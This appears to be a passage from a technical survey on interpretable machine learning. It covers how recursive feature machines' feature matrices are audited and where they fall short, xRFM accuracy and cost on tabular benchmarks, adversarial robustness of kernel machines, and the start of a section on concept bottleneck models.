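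A second experiment with stars shows why accuracy is a poor guide to such faults. The training set had 500 planes and 53 trucks. The network soon classified nearly all the training images correctly, but its test accuracy stayed at about 80%. With further training, the star's pixels gained weight and test accuracy rose to 99.38%. The test images had stars too, so the improvement came from learning the shortcut. An RFM trained on the same kind of data went from 55.8% to 100% in the same way. Someone watching only the accuracy would have thought both models were getting better at recognizing trucks.

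The lipstick photographs had no planted feature. The matrix's diagonal had large values at the eyes, and the experimenters used it as a mask to choose which pixels to replace. As described earlier, replacing those pixels reduced the network's accuracy far more than replacing the lips did. This is the strongest of the image audits because it used the matrix to make a prediction that could have failed. The matrix doesn't explain why the eyes were informative. One possible reason, which comes from knowing about makeup, is that people who wear lipstick often wear eye makeup too.

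### House prices, tree species, taxi tips and tumors

For tabular data, an auditor can match each diagonal entry to a named column. Beaglehole and colleagues did this for four xRFM models. In the model that predicts California house prices, longitude had the largest entry. In the one that predicts the dominant tree species at a location, the largest entries were for elevation, distance to roads and distance to points where fires had started.

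Only the model of New York taxi tips showed clear differences between leaves. The house-price and breast-cancer datasets were small enough for a single leaf, and in the tree-species model the leaves were generally similar. In the taxi model, pickup location was important in one leaf and much less so in another. In two of the three leaves shown, the fare code and a transit tax had neutral or reinforcing effects on the predicted tip. In the third, raising one had the opposite effect to raising the other. A single matrix for the whole dataset would have averaged these patterns. To find out which rides belong to the third leaf, an auditor also has to read the splits that lead to it.

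In the breast-cancer model, which classifies tumors from measurements of cell nuclei, the diagonal and the top eigenvector have their largest entries for different features. The largest diagonal entry was for the mean number of concave points in the outline of a nucleus. The largest entry in the top eigenvector was for the standard error of compactness, and its sign was opposite to that of concavity. Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that benign cells vary more in compactness than malignant ones, but the matrix alone can't establish this. If $v$ is an eigenvector then so is $-v$, so the signs show only that the two measurements push the prediction in opposite directions. An auditor needs the predictor or medical knowledge to tell which direction means "malignant", and earlier research had already linked concave points to malignancy.

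These readings are plausible, but that is weaker evidence than the lipstick experiment provided. Longitude would look like just as sensible a feature if it helped the model only because of a quirk in the dataset.

### Molecular fingerprints

Chemists often describe a molecule by a fingerprint, a list of numbers that record which fragments it contains. In *Interpretable QSPR Modeling using Recursive Feature Machines and Multi-scale Fingerprints*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained RFMs on fingerprints to predict how well molecules dissolve. How much the feature matrix revealed depended on the fingerprint. In the common Morgan fingerprint, which has 2,048 positions, unrelated fragments can share a position, so a large weight may not identify a single fragment. Shen and colleagues built a 311-number fingerprint in which each position has one meaning, and it also gave more accurate predictions.

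They then scored individual molecules with

$$\text{score}(x)=x^{\top}Mx,$$

where $x$ is the standardized fingerprint. This formula gives one number per molecule. The natural way to divide it among the features is to give feature $j$ the share $x_j(Mx)_j$, which can be positive or negative. Shen and colleagues interpret the sign of a feature's score as showing whether it makes the molecule more or less soluble.

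An auditor can't tell from the scores whether a fragment raises or lowers solubility, because the AGOP loses the signs of the slopes. A model trained to predict insolubility instead would have the same $M$ and the same scores. A chemist who wants to know whether a fragment raises solubility in a particular molecule needs the gradient for that molecule, which keeps its sign.

### Comparison with other importance scores

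Beaglehole and colleagues say that researchers still need to compare the AGOP with more widely used importance scores, including Shapley values. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging the effect of adding each input over every possible order. SHAP is the usual software for estimating them. Permutation importance is a simpler score that measures how much worse the predictions become when one column is shuffled.

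Shen and colleagues had already made a small comparison of this kind by applying all three methods to the same trained RFMs. The table shows how many of the RFM's ten highest-ranked features were also in the top ten from each of the other methods.

| Dataset | Fingerprint | Shared with permutation importance | Shared with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL (1,128 molecules) | MACCS, 167 positions | 8 | 8 |
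| | Morgan, 2,048 positions | 6 | 5 |
| | Their own, 311 positions | 6 | 5 |
| FreeSolv (642 molecules) | MACCS, 167 positions | 3 | 3 |
| | Morgan, 2,048 positions | 4 | 5 |
| | Their own, 311 positions | 9 | 9 |

Two random lists of ten from 167 features would share 0.6 features on average, so even the lowest figures are above chance. But if an auditor had checked only ten features of the FreeSolv model with MACCS keys, seven of the ten would have differed depending on the method. The top-20 lists for that model agreed better, sharing 13 and 11 features.

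Methods can agree and still be wrong, so testing them requires data for which the correct answer is known. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) created three classification tasks with 20 inputs, of which only five or six mattered, and trained neural networks on them. The AGOP method in this test explains single predictions. It multiplies the gradient for one case by the leading part of the AGOP, then multiplies each entry of the result by that input's distance from its average.

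| Task | Rank correlation with the correct answer: AGOP | SHAP | Importance given to irrelevant inputs: AGOP | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.71 | 0.64 | 7% | 16% |
| Sparse nonlinear | 0.52 | 0.51 | 24% | 41% |
| Interactions | 0.53 | 0.47 | 40% | 50% |

The AGOP method was also 350 to 1,650 times faster than SHAP. The accuracy comparison favored it, though, because Katakam defined the correct answer as the slope of the true function multiplied by either the input or the input's distance from the average. That is close to what the AGOP method computes but different from a Shapley value. On the interaction task, even the better method gave 40% of the importance to inputs that had no effect on the true answer.

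On real data, the advantage disappeared. Katakam took one dataset on personal income and one on credit card default, replaced each method's top-ranked inputs with their averages, and retrained the network. If a ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly. All five methods performed about equally, with the AGOP method last on income and third on credit. The test also averages explanations of single cases into one ranking, which is different from reading the diagonal.

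None of these experiments used xRFM, so the comparison that Beaglehole and colleagues asked for is still missing. It wouldn't be hard to begin, because *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) already ranks the inputs for California house prices with several versions of SHAP.

### Different functions with the same matrix

Suppose two inputs are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Consider the functions

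$$f(x)=x_1x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=\tfrac12\,(x_1^2+x_2^2).$$

The gradient of $f$ is $(x_2,x_1)$ and the gradient of $g$ is $(x_1,x_2)$. Each input has an average square of 1, and the average product of the two is 0, so both functions have the same AGOP:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Yet at (1, −1), $f$ is −1 and $g$ is 1. In $f$, the effect of each input depends entirely on the other, while in $g$ the inputs act separately. The matrix shows that both inputs matter equally, but not how the function uses them.

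More generally, for a function $\tfrac12x^{\top}Hx$ with a symmetric matrix $H$, the gradient is $Hx$, and for standard normal inputs the AGOP is $H^2$. Squaring removes the signs of the eigenvalues of $H$, which are 1 and −1 for $f$ but 1 and 1 for $g$. *Computing Active Subspaces Efficiently with Gradient Sketching* (Constantine, Eftekhari and Wakin, 2015) gives the version for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, where the AGOP is $H^2/3$.

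Other measures can distinguish the two functions. The Sobol' total index, a standard measure in engineering, is the share of the output's variance that involves a given input, alone or in combination with others. It is 100% for each input of $f$, because all the variance comes from their interaction, and 50% for each input of $g$. Gradients for single cases also differ. At (2, 0), $f$ responds only to $x_2$ and $g$ only to $x_1$. An auditor who suspects an interaction can look at individual gradients before averaging them.

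To recover the whole function, an auditor needs the predictor, which has one term for each training point. In xRFM, a single prediction can be a weighted sum of up to 60,000 similarities, one for each training point in the leaf. The feature matrix shows which differences between points affect those similarities, but it doesn't reduce the number of terms in the sum.

### Correlated inputs

When two inputs carry the same information, they share the credit, and both can look unimportant. Suppose a table lists floor area twice, in square feet and in square meters, and price depends on floor area with a slope of 1. After rescaling, the columns are identical. A kernel machine that treats all inputs alike gives each a slope of 0.5, and the AGOP for the two columns is

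$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

With one floor-area column, the diagonal entry would have been 1. Duplicating the column cuts each copy's entry to a quarter, and with ten copies each entry would be 0.01. Permutation importance has the same weakness, as *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) points out, because when one of two correlated columns is shuffled, the model still gets similar information from the other. In this example, shuffling one of the two copies raises the squared error by a quarter as much as shuffling the column would if it had no duplicate.

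The full matrix partly fixes this problem. Its four entries add up to 1, the squared slope when both columns rise together. An auditor can add up the entries for any group of columns known to be related, provided that xRFM kept the full matrix and not only its diagonal.

### Inputs without names

Pixels have no names, so an auditor can interpret the diagonal of the feature matrix only if the same part of the scene always appears in the same place. The star was always in the upper left corner, and the eyes occupy roughly the same area in every face photograph in the lipstick collection.

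Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, tested how much this matters. A small network classified 8-by-8-pixel images, each containing one of two four-pixel shapes. The diagonal of the AGOP served as a single map for all images, while Integrated Gradients, a common method, made a separate map for each. The score was a map's overlap with the true shape. When the shape stayed in place and multiplied the brightness of the background, the diagonal scored 0.337 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.048. When the shape moved and rotated, the diagonal scored 0.080, hardly better than the 0.061 of a random map, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.540. The network used the shape in both cases, but in the second, averaging over images spread the diagonal's weight across the whole picture.

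The numbers inside a neural network are even harder to read, because they have no names and no positions that a person can look at. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) avoids this problem in language models by learning directions for concepts that people chose in advance.

### The matrix on the four tests

The feature matrix is easy to read for tables of moderate size whose columns have clear names. It is less readable for aligned photographs and hard to read for moving objects and internal activations. Even for tables, an auditor needs outside information to decide whether columns are related or which way a direction points.

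Passing the rebuilding test can mean little. The kernel uses an input only through $\sqrt{M}x$, so those feature values always determine the prediction, but if $M$ is invertible, they also contain all the information in the original input. A more useful test keeps only the features an auditor has read. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did something close to this with face photographs. They kept the 2% of pixel values with the largest diagonal entries in the feature matrix and retrained a network on those alone. Accuracy rose in many of the tasks, so the selected pixels held enough information for the task, though the original network may have used others.

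An exact zero is more informative than a large entry. If an input's row and column in a leaf's $M$ are zero, the predictor in that leaf can't respond to that input. xRFM may still use the input to help decide which leaf a case goes to, so an auditor has to check the splits as well.

The lipstick audit shows that an auditor can use the feature matrix to find out that a model relies on the wrong evidence, if the auditor knows which evidence should count. The matrix can't guarantee that the model relies on the right evidence, since an RFM will weight the eyes as readily as the lips.

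In the lipstick experiment, changing the inputs that the matrix marked as important changed the predictions most, so the matrix also passed the intervention test at the level of the inputs. Editing the matrix itself takes more care. Setting an input's row and column to zero without refitting leaves coefficients fitted to the old distances. After refitting, the predictor can't use the input directly, but it can still use substitutes, such as square meters in place of square feet. In Katakam's income experiment, replacing the top 5 to 10% of inputs and retraining raised accuracy slightly for four of the five methods, from 81.5% to about 82%, and Katakam suggests that the network had switched to correlated inputs. To remove the influence of a sensitive attribute, an auditor would also have to find its substitutes, which requires knowing the correlations among the inputs, and $M$ doesn't record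 those.

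## How accurate are recursive feature machines, and what do they cost to run?

A readable feature matrix is of little use if its model predicts badly. In several large comparisons on tabular data, recursive feature machines have matched or beaten the standard methods with little computation. Newer pretrained models are probably more accurate on tabular data now, and good neural networks are much more accurate on photographs.

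### The original test on 121 datasets

Radhakrishnan and colleagues first tested the RFM on 121 tabular classification datasets from a 2014 benchmark that had already been used to compare 179 methods. The last column gives the share of datasets on which a method reached at least 95% of the best method's accuracy.

| Method | Average accuracy | Datasets within 95% of the best |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 85.37% | 86.0% |
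| Same kernel without feature learning | 83.76% | 74.4% |
| Random forest | 81.96% | 68.6% |
| Neural network | 79.37% | 53.7% |

The Laplace kernel machine in the second row is an RFM that never updates its feature matrix, so the 1.6-point gap between the first two rows is the gain from re-estimating the features. The fixed kernel was already 1.8 points ahead of the random forest, which means feature learning accounts for a little under half of the RFM's lead over the random forest. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that the fixed kernel generally fell further behind the RFM on the larger datasets.

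The RFM took 40 minutes to run the whole benchmark, compared with 5 hours for the neural networks on the same server. On a second benchmark, which included boosted trees and transformers, the RFM generally outperformed the other models and used 3,600 hours of computation, compared with their 20,000.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because competing methods have improved. In the newer comparison described next, RealMLP, a neural network designed for tabular data, has 21% less error than a plain network.

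### xRFM on 300 tables

Beaglehole and colleagues presented xRFM, the version that splits the data with a tree, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They tested it on TALENT, a benchmark of 100 regression and 200 classification datasets with 500 to 100,000 training rows each. TALENT covers 31 other methods, four of which handle only classification.

For regression, they divide the typical size of a model's errors by the standard deviation of the labels. A score of 0 is perfect, and a model that always predicts the average scores 1. To combine the scores $\varepsilon_i$ from $N$ datasets, they use a shifted geometric mean:

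$$\exp\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(0.01+\varepsilon_i)\Bigr).$$

The logarithm makes the same proportional reduction in error count about equally on hard and easier datasets. The added 0.01 keeps datasets with almost no error from dominating. Without it, going from 0.002 to 0.001 would count as much as going from 0.4 to 0.2.

xRFM had the lowest combined error, at 0.311. TabPFN-v2, a pretrained model, scored 0.323, and RealMLP scored 0.329. The best boosted trees, from the CatBoost program, scored 0.336, and a Laplace kernel machine without feature learning scored 0.373. The last comparison is less clean than the one in the original test, since xRFM also changes the kernel and adds the tree.

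xRFM ranked third overall on classification, but its rank depended on dataset size and the number of classes. The table gives average ranks, where lower is better.

| Datasets | xRFM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Regression (100) | 4.70 | TabPFN-v2, 6.55 |
| Two classes, over 10,000 rows (27) | 5.96 | RealMLP, 7.44 |
| Two classes, up to 10,000 rows (93) | 8.75 | TabPFN-v2, 5.02 |
| 3 to 10 classes (68) | 7.60 | TabPFN-v2, 7.15 |
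| More than 10 classes (12) | 5.46 | RealMLP, 3.75 |

The differences in accuracy are small. On the smaller two-class datasets, TabPFN-v2 averaged 86.4% and xRFM 85.6%. xRFM led on larger tables, but this may be partly because the benchmark's code limited TabPFN-v2 to 10,000 rows to avoid running out of memory.

On 70 of the regression datasets, using validation error to choose between xRFM and the boosted-tree method CatBoost lowered the combined error only from 0.339 to 0.338. A user who wants the feature matrix therefore loses little accuracy by using xRFM alone.

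### A second benchmark, tuning and prediction time

xRFM did less well on TabArena-Lite, a reduced version of the TabArena benchmark with 13 regression and 38 classification datasets. TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating borrowed from chess. It treats each dataset as a match between two methods. A lead of 100 points means that the stronger method should win about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means about 91%. The scale assigns 1,000 to a random forest with default settings.

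| Method | Regression | Several classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, tuned ensemble | 1721 | 1359 | 1461 |
| LightGBM, tuned ensemble | 1602 | 1418 | 1398 |
| CatBoost, tuned ensemble | 1558 | 1441 | 1364 |
| xRFM, tuned ensemble | 1563 | 1357 | 1310 |
| xRFM, tuned | 1504 | 1283 | 1251 |
| xRFM, default settings | 1236 | 1129 | 943 |

LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, has a lead over xRFM that corresponds to winning 56% to 62% of the time, so boosted trees were slightly ahead on every kind of task. An ensemble averages several models with different settings, which multiplies the number of feature matrices to inspect. An auditor who uses a single tuned xRFM instead loses 59 points in regression and two-class classification, and 74 in classification with more than two classes.

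The choice of datasets can't explain why xRFM ranks lower on TabArena-Lite than on TALENT. When Beaglehole and colleagues looked only at TALENT datasets that also appear in TabArena, xRFM still had the lowest error in regression and two-class classification. They suggest the cause may be a different search for settings, the use of cross-validation, or stronger versions of the rival methods. TabArena also scores classifiers differently, using log-loss when there are more than two classes. Log-loss penalizes confident wrong answers heavily, and Beaglehole and colleagues think correcting xRFM's probabilities after training could improve this score.

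xRFM depends heavily on tuning. With default settings, it did worse than a default random forest on two-class tasks. The tuning search covers the kernel's width and shape, the ridge penalty, and whether to keep the full AGOP or only its diagonal. The table gives median times on the regression tasks, in seconds per 1,000 rows.

| Method | Tuning and training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| xRFM, tuned | 366 | 0.09 |
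| LightGBM, tuned | 686 | 0.74 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 2,895 | 0.07 |
| RealMLP, tuned | 6,861 | 0.32 |
| TabDPT, default | 17 | 8.70 |
| xRFM, default | 1.65 | 0.08 |

At these rates, tuning xRFM on a table of 10,000 rows takes about an hour, compared with 8 hours for CatBoost and 19 for RealMLP. Prediction takes about a tenth of a millisecond per row, similar to CatBoost. TabDPT, a pretrained model, needs no tuning and rated 71 points above the tuned xRFM, but it takes almost 100 times as long to predict. For a model that makes millions of predictions a day, prediction time can matter more than training time.

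### Tables with up to 500,000 rows

Beaglehole and colleagues compared xRFM with boosted trees and several neural networks on 17 larger datasets, which had 70,000 to 500,000 rows. xRFM had the lowest error on five of the seven regression datasets. Its largest improvement over boosted trees was on a wave energy dataset, where its normalized error was 0.002, compared with 0.050 for the best boosted trees and 0.0024 for RealMLP.

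On the ten classification datasets, xRFM came second on average. It was the most accurate outright on three, including one for predicting tree species, where its error was 2.6% and LightGBM's was 3.3%. But it was the least accurate of the eight methods on two particle-physics datasets, Higgs and MiniBooNE. On Higgs, its error was 26.4%, and the best network's was 24.4%. The comparison included no pretrained tabular models.

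Splitting the data with a tree does not always improve accuracy. Beaglehole and colleagues compared xRFM with the original RFM, run with an approximate solver, on the seven TALENT datasets large enough for xRFM to split. xRFM had a lower error on five and a higher error on two. Some of its advantage may come from the new kernels rather than the splits.

### Where xRFM stands in late 2026

TabPFN-v2 and TabDPT are tabular foundation models, which are networks trained once on a large collection of often artificial tables. To make predictions for a new table, the network takes that table's labeled rows as input, without retraining. Newer versions have improved quickly since Beaglehole and colleagues made their comparison.

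Comparisons with RealMLP give a rough estimate of xRFM's current position. On TabArena-Lite, the tuned xRFM was 65 points above the tuned RealMLP in regression, 21 below it in multiclass classification and 3 above it in two-class classification. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report on a later model in the same family, gives ratings on the full TabArena. There, the foundation model TabICLv2, without tuning, is 126 points above the tuned RealMLP in regression and 180 above it in classification. Combining the two sets of results would put xRFM about 60 points behind TabICLv2 in regression and 180 behind in classification.

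Adding Elo differences from separate comparisons gives only an approximate result. The regression estimate is especially weak because it uses 13 datasets and TabICLv2's regression rating is uncertain by more than 150 points in either direction. The evidence for a gap in classification is stronger.

More recent models have moved further ahead. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a foundation model that rated 336 points above TabICLv2 in regression but ranked only seventh of 99 methods. If xRFM is 60 points behind TabICLv2, it would be about 400 behind TabAbax and would win about one comparison in eleven against it. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3.5-Thinking has the highest rating on the full benchmark and on each of four subsets. The models' developers wrote both reports, though they used a shared benchmark.

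Choosing xRFM for its feature matrix therefore now probably means giving up substantial accuracy on small and medium-sized tables. Foundation models don't provide a comparable object to inspect. Cheng, Gao and colleagues cite evidence that models with different designs end in a simple readout based on similarity, which resembles the last step of a kernel machine. But these similarities are between vectors computed inside the network, whereas xRFM's feature matrix applies to named columns.

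### What limits scale

The table of similarities between training points grows with the square of their number. At 8 bytes per entry, a table for 500,000 points would need 2,000 gigabytes. xRFM avoids this by splitting the data with a tree and working on one leaf at a time. A leaf of 60,000 points needs 29 gigabytes, however many rows the whole dataset has. The time for one prediction also grows little once the tree starts to split, because xRFM compares a new row only with the training points in its leaf. The deployed model still has to keep all the training rows, which may be a problem if they are confidential.

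The tree doesn't reduce the size of the feature matrix, which grows with the square of the number of inputs. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so its feature matrix would have almost 23 billion entries and take up 181 gigabytes, and each leaf would need its own matrix. Tables with categories can also have many inputs, because xRFM usually turns a column with 1,000 possible values into 1,000 inputs.

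To speed up the calculation for some kernels, xRFM zeroes the entries that link a categorical column to other columns. An auditor who sees one of these zeros can't conclude that the columns don't interact.

More rows also mean more to inspect. With at most 60,000 points per leaf, a dataset of 10 million rows would have 256 leaves, each with its own feature matrix. If the table had 100 columns, an auditor would have to read 25,600 numbers on the diagonals alone, plus the tree's 255 splits. Averaging the diagonals would give a single ranking of the columns, but it would hide the differences between groups that the tree is meant to capture. The auditor would also have to restore each matrix's original scale before averaging, because xRFM divides each leaf's matrix by its largest entry.

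Larger leaves would leave fewer matrices to inspect but would use more memory and slow training. Beaglehole and colleagues leave the effect of leaf size on accuracy to future work, so it is not known whether making a model easier to inspect in this way would reduce its accuracy.

### Robustness to deliberate changes

Accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't measure how a model handles adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a model give the wrong answer. In November 2026, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* compared kernel machines with neural networks on such inputs, using attacks that follow the model's own gradients. The experiments covered pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), Japanese characters, handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects, as well as three tables of data.

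Fixed kernels were often much more robust than networks with standard training. On Fashion-MNIST, a Laplace kernel machine and LeNet, a small convolutional network, both classified about 90% of unaltered images correctly. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, the kernel machine's accuracy fell to 66% and LeNet's to 27%. A larger network, WideResNet, started at 94% and fell to almost zero. On the Japanese characters, however, both networks were still more accurate than the kernel machine at 8 levels, and the kernel machine was ahead only at 20 levels and above.

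Feature learning can remove some of this robustness. The RFM was about as robust as the fixed kernel on Fashion-MNIST but clearly less robust on the characters and digits. Running more rounds made it more vulnerable. The results for house numbers (SVHN) show the trade-off, with the same kernel width for both models:

| Largest change per pixel, out of 255 | Fixed Gaussian kernel | Gaussian RFM |
|---|---|---|
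| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 1 | 58.2% | 71.1% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8 | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| 20 | 21.3% | 9.8% |

Learning features added 20 points of accuracy on unaltered images, but the RFM was less accurate than the model without learned features once the attacker could change each pixel by 4 levels. This is probably because the learned metric stretches distances along the directions that affect predictions most, so a small step along them has a larger effect. The experimenters chose the number of rounds by accuracy on unaltered images. Someone who expects attacks could include altered images in the validation data and might then prefer fewer rounds.

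Most of these attacks were developed against neural networks, so they may make kernel machines look safer than they are. The researchers think this is unlikely, and a second type of attack, which doesn't use gradients, showed no sign of hidden weaknesses in most of the models. The results also come from simple image datasets on which kernel machines are reasonably accurate, and they provide no guarantee for any individual prediction.

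On Fashion-MNIST, training an RFM took about 100 seconds, compared with 30 for the fixed kernel and 240 for LeNet. LeNet was faster when training against attacks, taking about 12 minutes compared with 24 hours for a kernel machine with a different loss function.

### Images and text without a pretrained network

RFMs can learn directly from pixels when the images are small, simple and aligned. Beaglehole and colleagues tested xRFM on 17 large datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, with each pixel treated as a column. On Fashion-MNIST, xRFM had the lowest error of the eight methods, 8.9%, though LightGBM's was almost as low. None of the eight was a convolutional network, the natural choice for images. WideResNet, which is a convolutional network, had an error of 6.4% in the robustness study, on a different split of the data.

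The gap is wider for less uniform pictures. On SVHN, the Gaussian RFM reached 82.5%, compared with 87.3% for the deep convolutional version. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, even the convolutional version was more than 25 points behind a good convolutional network. The robustness study used CIFAR-10 only for five two-class tasks, such as telling dogs from ships, which are much easier than choosing among all ten classes.

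A standard RFM has trouble with images in which an object, such as a dog, may appear anywhere, because its feature matrix is tied to fixed pixel positions.

The evidence for raw text is even weaker. The earlier experiment with a linear RFM on web text measured how the feature matrix depended on the amount of data but did not test whether the model could answer questions or write. None of these experiments shows an RFM matching a modern neural network at learning from raw text or from full-size photographs of varied scenes.

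## How do concept bottleneck models work, and how much accuracy do they give up?

A recursive feature machine learns which inputs matter, but a person can interpret the result only if those inputs have names, which pixels lack. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), people first choose a list of named concepts, such as "red body" or "has a crest", and the model predicts these from a photograph before it predicts the species. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for deep networks, and most later versions build on its design.

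### Two stages and two losses

The concept stage $g$ turns an input $x$ into $k$ concept scores, and the label stage $f$ turns those scores into a prediction:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c).$$

The label stage receives only the concept scores. To build such a model, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and add a second loss that trains each unit to predict its concept. Training requires concept labels $c$ as well as final labels $y$, but prediction on new inputs requires neither.

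Over $n$ training examples, the two losses are

$$\mathcal L_C=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ell_C\bigl(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\bigr),\qquad \mathcal L_Y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_Y\bigl(f(\tilde c_i),\,y_i\bigr),$$

where $\tilde c_i$ stands for either the true concepts or the predicted scores, depending on the training method. For a yes-or-no concept, $\ell_C$ is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Giving "crest" a probability of 0.9 on a crested bird costs 0.11, and giving it 0.1 costs 2.30.

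### Independent, sequential and joint training

In independent training, the two stages learn separately, with the label stage learning from the true concepts. The label stage receives predicted scores only when the finished model is in use.

In sequential training, the concept stage learns first and then stays fixed, and the label stage learns from the concept stage's predicted scores. The label stage can therefore adapt to the concept stage's mistakes, for example by giving little weight to beak shape scores if they are mostly noise.

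Joint training fits both stages at once by minimizing

$$\mathcal L_Y+\lambda\,\mathcal L_C.$$

A small $\lambda$ makes training favor accurate label prediction, and at $\lambda=0$ the model is an ordinary network. A very large $\lambda$ has the same effect as sequential training.

| Training | The label stage learns from | Label errors can change the concept stage |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | No |
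| Sequential | Predicted scores | No |
| Joint | Predicted scores | Yes |

If raising the crest score on photographs of cardinals reduces the species error, joint training will tend to raise that score even when the crest is out of view. How much it does so depends on $\lambda$. This is one source of leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the label beyond the concepts they are named after.

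### Results on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested all three methods on two tasks. The first uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts. Individual annotations were noisy, so the researchers used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same concept labels. The second uses 36,369 examples from a study of knee X-rays. Radiologists graded the severity of arthritis, which ranges from 0 to 3 in this task, along with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

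The table gives the share of wrong answers for birds and the root mean squared error for knees, so lower is better. An ordinary network has no concept scores, so its concept errors come from linear probes on its activations.

| Model | Species error | Bird concept error | Knee grade error | Knee concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
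| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

On the bird task, the joint model's error was 2.4 points higher than the ordinary network's. The gap was much larger when the concept stage was trained without the label, at 6.5 points for independent training and 6.8 for sequential. On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network.

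This comparison favors the CBMs because the ordinary network had no access to the concept labels. Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict both the concepts and the label, without computing the label from the concepts. Its error was 16.2% on birds and 0.425 on knees. The joint model's error was 3.7 points higher on birds and only slightly lower on knees.

A simplified analysis suggests why the knee task suits a bottleneck. Suppose that everything is linear, that $d$ inputs determine $k$ concepts, and that the concepts determine the label. Both the concepts and the label are noisy, and the variance of the label's noise is $r$ times that of the concepts' noise. With plenty of data, Koh and colleagues show that

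$$\frac{\text{excess error of an independent CBM}}{\text{excess error of an ordinary model}}\le\frac{1+rk/d}{1+r},$$

where excess error is the error above the lowest achievable. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and a label ten times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most 0.1. If the concepts are ten times as noisy as the label, the bound rises to 0.91. The analysis assumes that the concepts contain everything the label depends on, which is close to true for knees because radiologists use these concepts to assign the grade.

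The bottleneck can also reduce errors when a misleading pattern in the training data is absent at test time. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, while the CBMs misclassified 48% to 50%. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears against many backgrounds in training and the background is a poor predictor of it. The bottleneck would not help in this way if the concepts were tied to the background.

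### Correcting a concept by hand

In an intervention, a person replaces one concept score with their own value and reruns the label stage. A linear label stage might choose between two red birds, the northern cardinal and the summer tanager, by multiplying each concept score by a weight and adding the results.

| Concept | Weight for cardinal | Weight for tanager | Predicted score | After correction |
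|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red body | 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Crest | 2 | −1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The cardinal's total is 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2. The tanager's total is 3 × 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 2.4, so the model predicts a tanager. The probability of a cardinal is $1/(1+e^{0.2})$, or 45%. If a person sees the crest and sets its score to 1, the totals become 4.0 and 1.5, and the probability of a cardinal rises to 92%.

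On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a far larger change than any difference between the training methods. Accuracy on birds also improved substantially, but only after the experimenters corrected several groups of related concepts, such as all the wing colors.

Independent training gave the best results when the experimenters corrected every concept, because its label stage had learned from true concept values. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the knee task with $\lambda$ set to 0.01, inserting the true concepts slightly increased the error, because the label stage had learned from scores that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

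Entering a correction can also be awkward, because the label stage in the sequential and joint bird models takes unbounded scores rather than probabilities, and there is no obvious score for "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When they fed the label stage probabilities instead, interventions on the joint model worked better, but its error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

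These gains are optimistic for birds because the corrections came from the dataset's own labels. The simulation assumes that people never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species look alike.

### Hard concepts and concept embeddings

A hard CBM rounds each concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. In the cardinal example, the original scores become 1, 0 and 0, and the tanager label scores highest, 3 to 2. A crest score of 0.4 would give the same result as 0.1, so the label stage can't use small variations in the scores.

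Hard models are usually less accurate, as *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), combining hard concepts with independent training lowers performance because the two stages can't adapt to each other. Some hard models are designed to recover accuracy by modeling how concepts occur together. An autoregressive CBM predicts each concept using the ones it has already predicted, and a stochastic CBM learns the correlations among all of them. Both are slow to train. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CUB, the autoregressive version took 14 times as long to train as a standard CBM and the stochastic one took 9 times as long.

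Concept embedding models go the other way and give the label stage more information about each concept. In the design by Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, the network computes two vectors for each concept, $u$ for "present" and $w$ for "absent", along with a probability $p$ that the concept is present. The label stage receives the mixture

$$w+p\,(u-w),$$

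which moves from $w$ to $u$ as the probability rises from 0 to 1.

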